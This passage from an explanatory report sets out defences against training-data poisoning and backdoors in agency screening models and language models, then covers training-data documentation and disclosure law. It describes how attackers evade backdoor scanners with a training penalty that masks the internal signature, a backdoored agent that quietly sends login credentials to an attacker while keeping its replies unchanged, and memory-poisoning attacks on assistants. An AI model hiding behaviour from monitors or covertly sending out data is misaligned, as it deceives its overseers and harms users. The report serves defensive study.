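Unlike every method described so far, partitioning the training data doesn't rely on guessing what an attacker might do. NIST lists two versions, Deep Partition Aggregation and Deep Finite Aggregation, among certified defences.

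The agency divides its records into 50 separate slices, trains one model on each, and lets the 50 models vote on every application. Each record belongs to only one slice, so altering it can change at most one vote. Suppose 34 models vote to flag an application and 16 vote against. Each changed vote takes one from the winning side and adds one to the other:

| Altered records | Most votes the attacker can change | Result in the worst case |
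|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 34 to 16 |
| 8 | 8 | 26 to 24 |
| 9 | 9 | 25 to 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 24 to 26 |

The decision therefore withstands eight altered records, or nine if ties favour the original winner. In general, with two possible outcomes:

certified number = (winning votes − losing votes − 1) / 2, rounded down

The proof holds whatever the attacker writes in the altered records, including a backdoor trigger, but it depends on two conditions. First, the agency must assign records to slices by something an attacker cannot influence, such as a case number the agency issues itself. Otherwise, one altered record might move to another slice and affect two models. Second, training must be exactly repeatable, so that a change in one slice leaves the other 49 models unchanged.

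A certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct, since all 50 models could agree on a wrong flag. The agency should report how many decisions are both correct and certified. If the vote flags 760 of 1,000 applications with a material error, and 600 of those flags are certified to stay the same if eight training records are altered, recall is 76% and certified recall is 60%. The limit applies to records, not people, so one applicant who gets nine poisoned forms into the training data exceeds a limit of eight.

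#### The cost in accuracy and computing

Each model learns from only a fraction of the data, and more slices give more protection but weaker models. For the agency's 16,800 records:

| Slices | Records per model | Altered records that a unanimous vote withstands |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,680 | 4 |
| 50 | 336 | 24 |
| 501 | About 34 | 250 |

Amsterdam's welfare model was trained on 3,400 cases, so splitting them into 50 slices would have left only 68 for each model. If voting lowered the benefit model's recall from 80% to 76%, the agency would miss 40 more errors a month, which would cost €36,000 at the earlier estimate of €900 per missed error.

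Training 50 small models, each on a fiftieth of the data, may take little more computing than training one model on all of it. But the agency has to store all 50 and run them all on each application. The extra storage and computing are small for a screening model that handles 10,000 forms a month.

Training models on separate parts of the data and having them vote is rarely feasible for a large language model. With 50 models, the developer would have to run all of them to produce each answer, and each would be weaker because it had seen only a fiftieth of the text. Even a unanimous vote would withstand only 24 altered documents. Withstanding the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used would take at least 501 models. Voting is also difficult when every model words its answer differently.

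A developer could save money by fine-tuning 50 copies of one existing language model on separate slices of data, but the certificate would then cover only the fine-tuning data. If the original model already had a backdoor, all 50 copies could inherit it and vote the same way.

### What an operator can test without training the model

An agency that buys a language model cannot train a clean copy to compare it with. It also cannot rule out a backdoor by trying random phrases, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences and the agency does not know what the backdoor would do. Good results on ordinary questions do not rule one out either, because a backdoored model can also produce them. Scanners that search a finished model for signs of a backdoor can help, within limits that the next section covers.

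The agency can still test every stage it controls. If it fine-tunes the model on its own examples, it can run the procedure above with the supplier's model as the starting point. This shows how easily someone could poison the model through the agency's examples, but not whether the supplier's model was already poisoned. The agency should repeat the test when the supplier releases a new version, since it may take fewer or more poisoned examples to change the new model.

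Retrieved documents are the easiest stage to test because no training is necessary. Suppose the agency's assistant looks up the agency's guidance pages before answering applicants. Testers can make a private copy of the system and add false but harmless pages, such as pages that give the wrong opening hours for an office. They ask 100 questions about opening hours, with and without the false pages, and count how often the assistant repeats the false information. Varying the number of false pages produces the same kind of curve as a training test. If the assistant never repeats the false information in 100 independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The testers should also delete the false pages and ask again, in case the system has stored copies elsewhere.

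The agency depends on the supplier for the stages that the agency does not control. It can ask which attackers the supplier considered, which stages it tested, how many poisoned records it used, what behaviour it tried to produce and whether that behaviour survived later training. It can also ask for records of where the training data came from. If the supplier states its safety margin only as a percentage, the agency should ask for the size of the training set and convert the percentage to a number of documents.

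## Screening data and trained models for poison

Screening means searching for poisoned records before training, or for the backdoor they leave in the model afterwards. Fendley and colleagues measure separately how hard an attack is to detect in the data and in the trained model. An attack can be hard to detect at one stage and easy to detect at the other, so the benefit agency needs checks at both, and more once the model is in use.

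### Controlling who adds data

The agency can limit how many training records come from any one person. If it uses at most three applications per person, an applicant who needs 50 poisoned records has to apply under 17 identities.

That limit does not stop staff. An investigator who decides 600 cases a year could falsify 50 findings without help. If a colleague rechecks a random 30 of the 600 without seeing the first decisions, there is about a 93% chance that the sample includes at least one false finding, though the colleague might take it for an honest mistake.

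Developers who train on the public web have much less control. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet public datasets and other companies' models. IARPA ran TrojAI, a research programme on detecting and removing backdoors, for the US intelligence agencies.

### Hashes and signed versions

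A cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the code. If the agency hashes each batch of records on arrival and again just before training, it can tell whether anyone altered the batch in between. A supplier's digital signature also shows who issued the file.

Hashes are especially useful for datasets that consist of web addresses, because the content at an address can change after the list is compiled. But a hash cannot reveal poison that was already in the file when the agency first hashed it, and a supplier can unknowingly sign a poisoned file.

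Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files, which can run as soon as someone loads the model, from a backdoor in the model's weights (its parameters). Malware scanners look for malicious code, so a clean scan does not rule out a backdoor in the weights, which is not code.

### Duplicate and outlier filters

Software can easily find a sentence that an attacker has repeated in 50 forms. Duplicate filters can also catch light rewording by comparing short sequences of words. But they miss poison that the attacker words differently each time, and they flag honest applicants who copied a standard sentence from an advice charity.

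Outlier filters flag records that are unlike the rest. A trigger made of random characters stands out, but an ordinary phrase such as "as discussed with my landlord" does not. Clean-label poison is even harder to find, because a person who checks the record will agree with its label.

Outlier filters also flag records of honest people with unusual circumstances. If the agency deletes these records, the model has fewer examples to learn from and may make more mistakes about people like them. The agency should therefore check which groups the deleted records come from.

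### Classifiers and the base-rate problem

A classifier learns from examples of poisoned and clean records, then scores new ones. Suppose 250 of one million records are poisoned, and the classifier catches 95% of them with a false positive rate of 1%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 238 | 12 | 250 |
| Clean | 9,998 | 989,752 | 999,750 |
| Total | 10,236 | 989,764 | 1,000,000 |

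Only 2.3% of the flagged records are poisoned. At two minutes per record, staff would need about 340 hours to review them all, and their attention would probably slip because they would rarely find a poisoned one.

The developer could instead delete every flagged record without review. This would remove 1% of the clean data, which is often acceptable when data is plentiful. But the developer would not learn whether an attack had taken place, so nobody would look for the attacker or related records.

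The 12 records that get through are probably too few to install a backdoor like those that Souly and colleagues tested, where the lowest number that worked was about 20. But an attacker who expects the filter could insert 5,000 records, which would make up only 0.5% of the data and leave 250 after filtering. An attack that large is easier to notice, since about a third of the flagged records would be poisoned. The attacker could instead write records that the filter catches only 60% of the time, so 100 of the original 250 would get through.

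Even a small number of poisoned records can matter, so the developer should report how many it expects the filter to miss, and for what size and type of attack. A statement that the filter "catches 95%" gives neither the number missed nor the size and type of attack.

Two filters can work better than one. If each has the error rates above and their mistakes are unrelated, deleting every record that either one flags would leave fewer than one poisoned record on average and remove about 2% of the clean data. Reviewing only the records that both flag would reduce the number to check to about 325, of which 69% would be poisoned, but would miss 24 poisoned records. In practice, the filters' mistakes are likely to overlap, because a poisoned record that reads like ordinary text may get past both.

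The benefit agency has an easier job because it has only 16,800 records. If 50 were poisoned, the same filter would flag about 215, including 47 or 48 of the poisoned ones. Rechecking all the flagged records at two hours each would take about 430 hours, which is feasible once a year.

All these figures assume that poison looks different from clean data. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

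### Scanning the trained model

A scan of the finished model does not require access to the training data, so it suits an agency that buys its model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft developed for language models. It makes use of the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings. The output often resembles fine-tuning examples, especially poisoned ones.
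2. It finds strings of characters that recur in this output.
3. It places pieces of those strings before ordinary questions and scores each piece on three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the piece while processing the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
4. It tests the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's answers by more than a set amount.

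The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on the clean models.

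With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. Even at a rate of 1%, scanning a public repository of 10,000 models, 10 of them with a backdoor, would flag about 9 backdoored models and 100 clean ones. But the scanner also outputs the suspected trigger, so a person can quickly dismiss many false alarms by trying it.

The test conditions also made detection easier. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, about 1,300 out of 2,600 for the fixed sentence, and a model trained on less poison might memorise less of it. All 41 fixed-sentence models had the same trigger. Users don't have to know the trigger before running the scanner, but its last step checks only for near-identical answers to different questions or for insecure code. Detecting a backdoor that made the benefit agency's assistant give wrong deadlines would require a new test.

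Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on the fixed-sentence models:

| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both rival scanners detected fewer backdoors than their developers had reported. Microsoft's scanner might also do worse when others test it on their own models.

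#### Backdoors of a different kind

A trigger can be a topic or a situation instead of a fixed string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked whether a backdoor they had trained left the memorised examples that Microsoft's scanner relies on. They found only weak evidence of memorisation. This could be because the backdoor responds to meaning rather than a fixed string, or because only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger.

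Their own method starts with a public model that they assume is clean. They train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. Since those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then give both models 518 groups of test prompts and rank the groups by how much the models' internal activity differs. Groups related to the trigger should rank near the top.

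Each ranking received a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. For a backdoor that responds to an obsessive love of Harry Potter, the score was 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor that requires both a claim to work for the federal government and a request for a policy position, the score was 0.62, compared with 0.31 for a random order.

The method produces a ranking for every model, including clean ones, so a person has to decide whether the top prompts are suspicious. The researchers also manually added a few groups of prompts related to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would include such prompts, but an agency that doesn't know the trigger can't make sure its own collection does.

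Other attempts to find triggers based on meaning have been less successful. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor did and searched only for its trigger. Their methods worked on deliberately simple models but failed in more realistic settings.

TrojAI's detectors easily overfit to the models they were trained on. They also raised false alarms on clean models, because a model can learn a shortcut from ordinary data, such as linking cows with grass, that acts much like a planted trigger. Detection got harder as models grew, and Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion parameters among the areas that still need work.

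### Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

A detection rate measured on ordinary backdoors shows how well a detector works against attackers who haven't tried to avoid it. A real attacker may have read the detector's paper or downloaded the detector. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes one way such an attacker can avoid detection. The attacker adds a penalty during training whenever the model's internal activity looks different with the trigger present, so the model learns to hide the backdoor while it learns the backdoor itself.

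*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a detector against such an attacker. The detector monitors activity in all of a model's layers during use. With the penalty, 15.5% of attacks of one type still succeeded, compared with 2.0% and 0.0% for two others. Making the penalty 2.5 times as strong raised the first rate only to 16.5%. The researchers think an even stronger penalty would stop the backdoor from working reliably.

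Haselhorst and colleagues also found that an attacker could not hide from their method without weakening the backdoor. Both results are encouraging, but each covers only attackers who used a particular kind of penalty, and a different approach might work better. Many developers of detection methods have not tested them against attackers who adapt to avoid detection. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), which covers small add-on files for fine-tuning a model, assumes an attacker who does not adapt and describes adaptive attacks as an open problem.

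An agency choosing a scanner should ask for a test in which the attackers had the scanner, its settings and enough time to practise evading it. The results should count only models whose backdoors still work, because an attacker who evades the scanner by destroying the backdoor poses no threat. The agency should also ask for a test on unseen models, which exposes a detector that has only learned the quirks of its training set. TrojAI did this by running its teams' detectors on models that the teams could not inspect.

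### Watching the system in use

Monitoring can catch a backdoor that every earlier check missed, but only after someone has used it. Suppose an attacker's phrase hides 10 faulty applications a month among the benefit agency's 8,600 unflagged ones. If checkers examine a random 500, they have about a 45% chance of seeing at least one of the 10. They would also find about 12 ordinary missed errors, so the planted one would not stand out. Comparing the wording of all the missed errors they find over several months would give them a better chance of spotting the phrase.

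Some detectors examine a language model's internal activity or its output as it answers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites simple classifiers that almost perfectly separated triggered from normal activity in test models. The base-rate problem applies here too. If 5 of 10,000 answers a month involve a trigger, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 100 false alarms and at most 5 real ones.

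How well these detectors work can also depend on what the backdoor does. *LoRAScan* (2026) compares several, including ConfGuard, which looks for unusually confident output. ConfGuard worked well on backdoors that make a model refuse requests, because refusals use predictable phrases. It did poorly on backdoors that remove safety limits or make answers negative.

Reading a model's answers can miss a backdoor that affects only its actions. The backdoored agent in *SilentCall* was triggered by a system date in 2026. It then sent login credentials to an attacker while giving users the same reply as before. If the benefit agency lets its assistant look up files or send messages, the agency should log and check every such action as well as the text.

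### Poison that arrives after release

An attacker can poison a model at any time if it keeps learning from its users. Suppose the attacker sends 250 poisoned records every month and the filter catches 95%. About 12 get through each month, so after a year the training data contains about 150. Checking only the latest batch would never show this build-up, so the agency should also screen the whole collection before each retraining. Holding new records for a few weeks would give staff time to notice a sudden run of similar ones.

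Saved memories are open to the same kind of attack as retrieved documents. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) shows this in assistants that remember facts between conversations. An outside document causes the assistant to store a false memory, which can influence a later conversation. The attack worked on models including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Telling the models to resist it protected them inconsistently.

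A scan of the model cannot find this kind of poison, because the scan does not cover stored memories or documents. The agency can restrict its assistant to approved guidance pages and save a dated copy of each page the assistant reads. If the assistant must search the open web, the agency can at least use the saved copies to trace a false answer to its source. The agency can also require approval before the assistant stores anything from an outside document, and delete memories after a set time.

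### Confirmed attacks and demonstrations

*Hidden in Memory* and *SilentCall* demonstrate attacks that researchers built, so they show what an attacker could do but are not evidence that attackers have done it. The same is true of a test on a commercial product if the researchers supplied the poison.

Confirming an attack requires evidence that someone deliberately placed the data, that a system in real use took it in, and that its behaviour changed as a result. A false web page written to mislead chatbots meets only the first condition until someone shows that a chatbot used it. The clearest cases, such as Microsoft's Tay, are those from NIST's list described earlier.

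The number of confirmed attacks is weak evidence about how often poisoning happens. A working backdoor causes no visible fault until someone triggers it, and a company that finds one may not disclose it.

### After finding poison

If staff find the same odd phrase in several records from one batch, they should quarantine the whole batch by keeping a copy but blocking its use in training. Deleting it would destroy evidence of who supplied the records and what else they supplied. If the system retrieves documents, staff should also remove the suspect pages from the live index and clear any copies or memories the system has stored.

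Filters will probably miss some of the poisoned records. If two unrelated filters search the same data, the overlap between their results gives a rough estimate of the total. Suppose one filter finds 30 poisoned records, the other finds 20, and 15 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 20 / 15 = 40. The filters have found 35 different records between them, so about five remain. The true number is likely to be higher, because both filters tend to miss the best-hidden records.

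The agency then has to trace every model trained on the batch, including any fine-tuned from an affected model. This is quick if it has a list of the batches used to train each version. It should also search past applications for the phrase and reopen those the model did not flag.

The quickest remedy is to restore a version from before the batch arrived. If there isn't one, caseworkers can choose the cases while the technical team trains a new model from scratch without the suspect data. Retraining a large language model this way may be too expensive.

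Repairing the poisoned model is less reliable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that ordinary safety fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor, although specialised methods can reduce the risk. One method from TrojAI, called SEAM, retrains the model on randomly labelled data until it loses both its normal task and the backdoor, then restores the task by training on a small set of correctly labelled examples. Reese and colleagues still describe removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem.

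Before deploying the replacement, the agency should test it with the phrase it found. In the 200-application test described earlier, a clean model should miss about 40, usually between 29 and 51. If the new model misses 80, some of the backdoor is probably still there. Testers should also try fragments of the phrase, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In their smallest model, a single piece of the five-piece trigger did so about half the time. The agency also has to repeat its error-rate and group comparisons, as it does after any retraining.

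## Documenting training data and checking the documents

The benefit agency can trace a poisoned batch only if it kept a list of the batches used to train each version of its model. A good record of the training data also lets a reader judge whether the data suits the model's purpose, see who is missing from it, and repeat the training.

These tasks require different information. To judge whether the data is suitable, a reader needs to know what the labels mean and who assigned them. To see who is missing from the data, they need the rule that decided which cases were included. To repeat the training, they need the exact files, code, settings and random seed. A description such as "investigation results from 2025" gives a rough idea of the contents but is not enough for any of these tasks.

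### Formats for the record

Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modeled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they built it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, which uses they recommend and who maintains it. In 2022 Google researchers introduced data cards, which arrange similar content in short blocks so that a manager can read the overview and an engineer can look up the details. Both use ordinary prose, which software can't easily check.

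In 2024, the industry consortium MLCommons released Croissant, a machine-readable format for documenting datasets. A Croissant file lists each data file with its hash and describes every column, so software can find, load and check the dataset. An extension adds fields for how people collected and labelled the data and for known biases.

A bill of materials is a list of parts, which software companies use to find every product that contains a faulty component. The two main standards are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP. Both now cover models and datasets. An entry can give a dataset's version, supplier, licence and hash, and link it to the models trained on it.

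| Format | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet or data card | Judging suitability and seeing who is missing | Goes out of date unnoticed |
| Croissant | Loading the exact files and checking that they are unchanged | The basic version has little about how people chose the cases |
| SPDX or CycloneDX | Tracing a bad batch to every affected model | Has little about what the labels mean |

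An organisation with dozens of models needs a bill of materials, because searching dozens of prose documents is slow. The benefit agency has one screening model, so a datasheet and a list of file hashes would be enough.

### An entry for the benefit-screening model

Each year the agency retrains its model on the findings for the 16,800 flagged applications, out of 120,000 in total. A short entry for that data might look like this:

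| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Training the screening model to predict material errors |
| Records | 16,800 applications from 2025, of which 9,600 contain a material error |
| Label | One investigator's decision. A second person rechecked 5% without seeing it |
| How cases got in | The previous model flagged them. The 103,200 applications it did not flag are absent |
| Groups | 12,048 from Group A and 4,752 from Group B (28%, compared with 20% of applicants) |
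| Changes to the data | Staff removed names, addresses and bank details |
| Unsuitable uses | Estimating how common errors are, or how they differ between groups |
| Version | 2025-2, with the file's hash. Used to train screening model 7 |
| Person responsible | The head of data, who reviews the entry before each retraining |

The row on how cases got in is the most important. Without it, a reader who saw that 57% of the records contain an error might conclude that most applicants make mistakes, when only about 10% do. The labels reflect who was investigated, which is the selective labels problem described earlier. If the previous model flagged too many people in Group B, that group is also overrepresented in this file. The next team can learn from the documentation not to treat the file as a sample of all applicants, although documenting these two problems does not correct them.

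### Measuring the quality of a record

Four qualities are measurable:

| Quality | Calculation | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Records with a known source / all records | 114,000 / 120,000 = 95% |
| Accuracy | Entries that match the original document / entries checked | 188 / 200 = 94% |
| Traceability | Records that staff can follow to their source file and to every model trained on them / records tried | 45 / 50 = 90% |
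| Currency | Models in use whose entry describes the exact data behind them / models in use | 3 / 4 = 75% |

Accuracy and traceability are estimated from random samples, so they need confidence intervals. If 188 of 200 sampled items match, the 95% interval is about 90% to 97%. Traceability checks should also have a time limit, because a trace that takes three weeks is of little use during an attack.

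Documentation is easy to leave out of date. If the agency retrains its model in March and last updated the entry in January, the entry may describe the old training data fully and accurately but not the data used in March. The indicators in *TEDI* (2025) for judging dataset documentation include whether it covers versions, the removal of records and the withdrawal of the whole dataset.

#### How completeness misleads

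Suppose the agency has 20 offices that each handle 6,000 applications a year. A completeness of 95% could mean that every office is missing the source for 300 records, or that one office is missing it for all 6,000 and the other 19 have complete records.

The second case is much worse. About 840 of that office's applications would be in the training data, 5% of the total. If the office's form recorded weekly income and the other forms recorded monthly income, the technical team could not find and correct the affected records. If someone at the office had tampered with findings, the team could not remove the office's batch.

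Records missing from one office can come mostly from one group. If 4,800 of the 6,000 missing records belong to Group B, completeness is 99% for Group A and 80% for Group B. The agency should therefore calculate completeness for each office, month and group, and report the lowest figure next to the average.

The score also depends on what counts as filled in. "Various sources" fills a field but tells the reader almost nothing, and an entry with 19 of 20 fields complete is nearly useless if the empty field is the one for how cases were selected. It helps to count vague answers as blank and give important fields more weight.

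### How complete documentation is in practice

Hugging Face, a large website for sharing datasets and models, offers a template for documenting datasets in "dataset cards". In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a card with any content, but those datasets accounted for 95.0% of downloads.

Software then searched the 7,433 non-empty cards for the template's five section titles and checked whether each section had any content. All five sections were filled in for 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, compared with 7.9% of datasets with cards but no downloads. Good documentation may attract users, or popular datasets may get more attention from their owners, and the study can't show which explanation is right. The search also didn't assess whether the text was true or useful.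 In the top 100 cards, the section on social impact, biases and other limitations made up 2.1% of the text.

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found a similar pattern on several sites. On a scale from 0 to 1, completeness was 0.92 for descriptions of what a record contains and 0.95 for tasks people had already used the data for. It was 0 on every site for analysis of how the data might affect the people in it. The study attributes many of the high scores to the sites' forms, which prompt for particular facts. An agency can do the same by making "how cases got in" a compulsory field.

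Links from models to their training data are even rarer. Of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, only 7.1% had a training dataset listed in their metadata, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). Developers of some other models may list the datasets elsewhere, such as in a paper, but software that uses metadata to trace a bad dataset would miss those models.

#### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

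*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large AI developers on what they disclose, using 100 indicators worth one point each. Seven companies submitted reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by 9.7 points on average.

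The average final score was 41 out of 100, and training data was among the weakest areas. Twelve indicators cover how a company acquired its data, including the five largest sources of each kind. Another five cover the data's size, languages and subjects, whether outsiders have access to it, and whether they could recreate it:

| Company | Acquiring data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
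| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

Without IBM, the second average would be 8%. An agency choosing a supplier should look beyond a single score. AI21 Labs, for example, explained well where it got its data but not how much there was or which languages it covered.

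The average overall score was 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. Part of the fall must come from changes to the test, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and some became stricter. There is also direct evidence that companies disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. The index covers models current in May 2025, so it is a better guide to companies' disclosure habits than to the data behind their latest products.

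### The EU's public summary of training content

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the Commission describes as a "common minimal baseline". The template has three parts:

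- **General information:** the provider, the model, the types of data and a broad size range for each.
- **Data sources:** large public datasets by name, private and licensed data, websites the provider scraped, data from its users, and synthetic data. For scraped content, the provider lists the top 10% of web domains by volume. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
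- **Processing:** how the provider respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office could begin enforcing it on 2 August 2026, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Few companies had complied by January 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, although many large providers had released updated models since the template came out. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements. The search predates enforcement, so it does not show how many companies comply now.

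The researchers found four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft that may not have been meant as one. They scored them on 242 points, such as whether the provider gave a contact address, and gave more weight to the important ones:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
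| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

In the part of the template meant for details of public datasets, Microsoft states that it follows laws on personal information. Bielik lost points for referring readers to outside papers instead of listing its sources.

The scores are a rough guide. One researcher scored each document and the other checked the result, so the two judgements were not independent. The paper also describes the overall figures as plain averages of the section scores, but they don't match. Bielik's overall usefulness score is reported as 71%, while its section scores average 83%. A high score may also reflect how little a company had to disclose. Bria, for example, trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires little detail. Most importantly, the researchers had only the published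 documents, so they could not check whether those matched the real training data.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems available to Californians, including free ones, if the developer released or substantially changed them on or after 1 January 2022, as the California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency* (2024) sets out. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its website. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve required topics. They fall roughly into these groups:

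- the datasets' sources or owners, and how the data serves the system's purpose
- the number and types of data points, with ranges allowed for the number
- whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information or aggregate consumer information
- how and why the developer cleaned or changed it
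- when the developer collected it and first used it, and whether the system used synthetic data

Neither California's AB 2013 nor the EU template requires developers to list individual works, so an illustrator can learn that a developer scraped a certain website but not whether it used a particular drawing. The EU template requires more detail about sources, because developers must name domains, while AB 2013 covers the presence of personal information more directly.

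Neither rule applies to the benefit agency's screening model, which is not a general-purpose model and does not generate content. The relevant rules are the EU's training-data requirements for high-risk systems, described earlier. The supplier of the agency's language-model assistant would have to publish a summary of its training data. In California, an agency that substantially changed the assistant by fine-tuning it might have to publish its own summary.

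#### Compliance and the xAI case

Developers have complied by publishing broad descriptions of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure as covering all its systems together. The disclosure lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to about 2018. xAI's disclosure also names broad categories. An agency could not use either disclosure to judge whether a particular model suits its purpose.

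xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, is too vague and destroys trade secrets. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continues. The court treated the summaries as commercial speech, which the government can regulate more easily than political speech. Under the test it applied, the law must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. Judge Bernal thought it implausible that no consumer could make use of the information. On vagueness, the judge noted that a precise list follows the phrase "high-level summary", and that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease in its own complaint.

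The ruling left open the possibility that evidence will show such summaries to be of little use to consumers, which can partly be measured. If people who were given the summaries chose no better systems than people who weren't, xAI's case would be stronger, although the state could respond by demanding more detail.

A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The law remains in force. It sets no penalty of its own, but a legislative analysis identified California's unfair competition law as a likely way to enforce it. The state's Justice Department has requested money for enforcement.

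### Why developers disclose so little

The main commercial argument is that a source list is a trade secret. xAI said that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). On appeal it added that even a partial account could show rivals which data to collect. The argument could hold for an unusual source or a recipe for mixing data. It is much less convincing when a company only has to disclose that it trained a model on public web pages, because competitors already assume that. Judge Bernal found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

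Legal exposure is probably a stronger motive for secrecy. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about training data, and that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. A company that used pirated books may avoid a lawsuit by not naming the source, since naming it would give the authors' lawyers evidence. But one stated aim of the EU rule is to help rights holders enforce their rights. The incentive to stay silent is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory, because voluntary disclosure puts honest companies at a disadvantage.

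Organizations that withhold records for privacy should still describe them. The benefit agency can't publish its applications, but it can publish how many came from each office and group, leaving out very small counts that might identify someone. An auditor bound by confidentiality can inspect what the agency withholds.

Some companies gave weaker reasons for not taking part in the index. One said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency did not suit a company that sells to businesses. But the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. IBM scored 95 points, so a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything the index covers, though IBM may have less to lose than a company whose main product is a chatbot.

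The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting the law, argues that a few large companies control information the public needs about systems it increasingly relies on. A public summary, plus confidential access for auditors, would meet much of that need without exposing real secrets.

### Checking whether a record is true

A detailed record can still be false or incomplete. In a copyright case, Meta listed only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as material it had used to train its AI. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The judge doubted the list because the number was implausible, so a false list with a more plausible number, such as 9,000 issues, might not have been questioned.

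#### Hashes and logs

The benefit agency can give an auditor the hash of its training file before training starts, so the auditor can later confirm that the file is unchanged.

The agency can use a hash tree to show that one record was in the file without revealing the others. It hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left, which it gives to the auditor. For 16,800 records, the agency can later prove that a given record was included by supplying that record and about 15 hashes.

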